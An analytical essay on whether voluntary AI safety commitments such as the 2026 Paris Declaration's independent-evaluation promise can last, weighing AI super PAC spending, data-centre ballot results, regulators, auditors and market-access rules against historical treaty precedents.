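Investors and executives in the AI industry spent heavily on the 2026 elections through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums if they do not coordinate with candidates. The largest network, Leading the Future, opposes strict regulation, and its main funders included an OpenAI executive and investors in the company. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has received money from Anthropic. The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to The Intercept's count, which is summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). That total included $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a losing candidate who had written an AI safety bill as a New York legislator.

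Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost in the general election. Republicans did poorly overall, so this does not prove that voters were punishing AI money.

Opponents of data centres did much better. Towns and counties in ten states voted on 41 measures to restrict construction, and the industry lost 40 of them, according to *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) attributes the results to electricity costs, local control and the speed of expansion. The issue also reached statewide races in Texas, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wants to end a tax exemption for data centres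 that may cost the state $3.3 billion.

Not all of these voters would defend AI safety agreements. A company could pay for its own electricity, use less water and still release a model that no outsider had tested. Unions also focus on their members' immediate interests. Hollywood writers won limits on AI in scripts after a strike in 2023, and the Teamsters have pushed for laws that require a human driver in heavy self-driving lorries. Either group might join a wider coalition, but neither has much reason to fight over who evaluates a model.

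The organisations with the most direct interest in evaluation are small. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) lists LawZero, SaferAI and AI Safety Connect among the civil society groups that signed the Paris Declaration of November 2026. They have expertise but little of the money or local membership that home-schoolers and farmers have used to influence politicians.

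### The promise of independent evaluation

The Paris Declaration's promise on independent testing is weak, even though 86 per cent of Americans support something like it. In the text that the Government of the Netherlands published, developers agree to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company could keep the promise without changing its practices.

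Suppose a developer gives an outside evaluator three weeks with each new model in 2026 but only three days in 2027. The evaluator and some employees would notice. But the evaluator may have signed a confidentiality agreement and will want the company's next contract. Employees could use the confidential whistleblower channels that governments promised, once those exist. Everyone else would depend on another promise in the declaration, to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. If companies did that, readers could see that a developer had shortened or dropped a test.

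The losses would be small and scattered at first. The evaluator would lose some work, and rival companies that still allowed three weeks would lose time. Hospitals and banks using the model would take on more risk without knowing it. By contrast, people's mail might have stopped if the United States had left the Universal Postal Union.

A chief executive could make the change alone. The nine governments that signed the declaration have no vote on it and could block it only if their national law already required the test. The declaration contains no penalty or exit procedure, so the company would not have to announce anything, though it might face bad publicity and awkward questions from ministers. OpenAI and Anthropic would have a further reason for caution because they promised the White House an outside auditor, but a three-day test might satisfy both the declaration and that promise.

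### Ways to make the promises last

A law is the most direct remedy. President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI in a day, but he cannot repeal California's safety statute, and only Congress could repeal a federal one. It can still do so, as it did with the clean energy credits within three years. Laws are also slow to pass. Democrats won control of Congress in November, as Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, but Trump can veto their bills and prefers that companies police themselves. A detailed statute might also lock in tests that soon become useless, so Congress would do better to require independent evaluation and let a regulator update the methods.

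That regulator might last longer if it stayed out of party politics. The Incidents at Sea Agreement survived partly because naval officers ran it, and the British and American AI institutes have survived changes of government. Voters also like the idea of independent regulation. Navigator found that 48 per cent trusted independent experts to regulate AI, more than any other choice, and MediaPost's *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) cites a Harvard–Harris poll in which 74 per cent wanted a bipartisan agency to do it. Experts may still have time to persuade voters in both parties, which Guisinger and Saunders's experiment found they could do on issues that had not yet divided the parties. Democrats and Republicans are 13 to 22 points apart in the polls above, compared with 40 points on climate policy in that experiment. However, a technical body is safe only while closing it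 would cause trouble, and Trump left the lead and zinc study group because hardly anyone would miss it.

Paid auditors could give the promises a domestic constituency. DuPont came to support the Montreal Protocol when it could sell substitutes for the chemicals the protocol restricted, and companies that sell audits would similarly gain from rules requiring audits. The White House Accord may start a market for audits, since six companies have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026. But auditors might defend the requirement to buy audits without defending honest audits. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage bonds, and many top-rated bonds later failed. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing the auditor and charging the company. Even then, there is little evidence beyond the Montreal case that auditors would become an effective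 lobby.

Governments could also refuse to let untested models into their markets. Thailand fixed its aviation oversight after other countries restricted its airlines, and a future ban on trade with non-members helped persuade the US Senate to approve the Kigali Amendment. The European Union already has a tool of this kind in its AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models. But governments have to be willing to use such tools against American companies, and the EU and Japan might not be, since they accepted higher American tariffs in 2025 without retaliating. Market restrictions also cannot stop people from downloading a model that its developer has published, or address dangers that arise while a company is training a model or using it internally.

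Early irreversible steps worked well in Panama and North Macedonia, but AI offers few of them. For example, a company can cancel an evaluator's access with an email. Publishing test results and incident reports is probably the best candidate, because nobody can take them back once others have copied them. However, developers can train models to pass published tests. The South Korean case also shows that it matters who takes the irreversible step. A government that gave companies legal protection in exchange for future testing might have nothing left to withhold if the testing stopped.

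Broad public campaigns have the weakest record, even though their cause is the most popular. Support of 82 per cent did not save the nuclear test ban, and attention to SALT II produced more opponents than supporters. The data centre votes are more encouraging, but those voters were deciding about something in their own town, and an evaluation clause has no physical site. EconoTimes quotes Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, as saying that AI "faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Campaigners would probably achieve more by asking for a specific law than by asking people to care about a declaration.

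If governments could pursue only one of these options, market access backed by law looks best. A breach would quickly cost the company money, a feature most of the durable agreements share. This option also needs the most political courage, and the other five might help mainly by making it easier to adopt.

### Where the comparison with older agreements may fail

Only a few companies can build the most capable models, which could make an agreement easier to reach and monitor than a climate treaty. The Montreal Protocol is a partial precedent, since a small number of chemical companies made most CFCs. But with so few companies, one departure could ruin the agreement. The other eleven countries were able to continue the Trans-Pacific Partnership without the United States, but a testing regime that lost a leading developer would miss some of the models it most needed to cover.

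AI also changes much faster than anything in the historical cases. A leading model can be out of date within months, so an agreement that stays in force for a decade could become irrelevant in its second year. The coffee agreements, which governments renegotiated every few years, may be a better model than the Panama Canal treaties.

Military rivalry is a more serious difficulty. The United States and the Soviet Union observed SALT II partly because each could count the other's missile launchers by satellite. A satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot show what its computers are doing. The US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement on climate change gave other countries no good reason to raise their emissions, but a government that suspects a rival of secretly building a stronger model has an obvious reason to build one too. Neither the United States nor China signed the Paris Declaration,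 so military rivalry has not yet tested it.

Companies have also signed many of these texts, and theories about ratification and elections were not designed for companies. A chief executive can join an agreement without a Senate vote and leave it without facing voters. But companies have customers, employees and shareholders, who may notice things the public misses. They can also face lawsuits that governments do not. American consumer protection law forbids deceptive claims, so a company that advertises independent testing and then skips it could be sued. This legal risk might make a company's public promise harder to abandon than a president's.

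### Whether a short-lived agreement is still worth having

Some agreements were useful before they ended. Iran kept to its enrichment limits for more than three years, and the SALT II limits held through some of the worst years of the Cold War. Koremenos argues that a short agreement can be serious if it achieves its purpose in the time available. An AI commitment that lasted two years might cover several generations of models, and evaluators would keep the methods and experience they gained. If negotiators waited for organised public support, the most dangerous models might arrive first.

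This argument is strong when the alternative is no agreement, but weaker if a voluntary promise takes the place of a law. Suppose that independent evaluation would lower the chance of a serious accident by one percentage point a year. A voluntary agreement that lasts two years would then prevent about two points of risk, and a law that lasts ten years would prevent about ten. If signing the agreement made the law more than 20 percentage points less likely to pass, the expected loss would be more than two points (20 per cent of ten), and the agreement would do more harm than good.

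Nobody knows how large that effect is, and the evidence so far is mixed. California turned part of the Seoul commitments into legal duties within two years, which suggests that voluntary commitments can prepare the way for a law. Duball, however, read the White House Accord as a sign that the federal government would keep relying on self-regulation. The administration could now answer demands for a federal statute by pointing to the auditors the companies have promised to hire.
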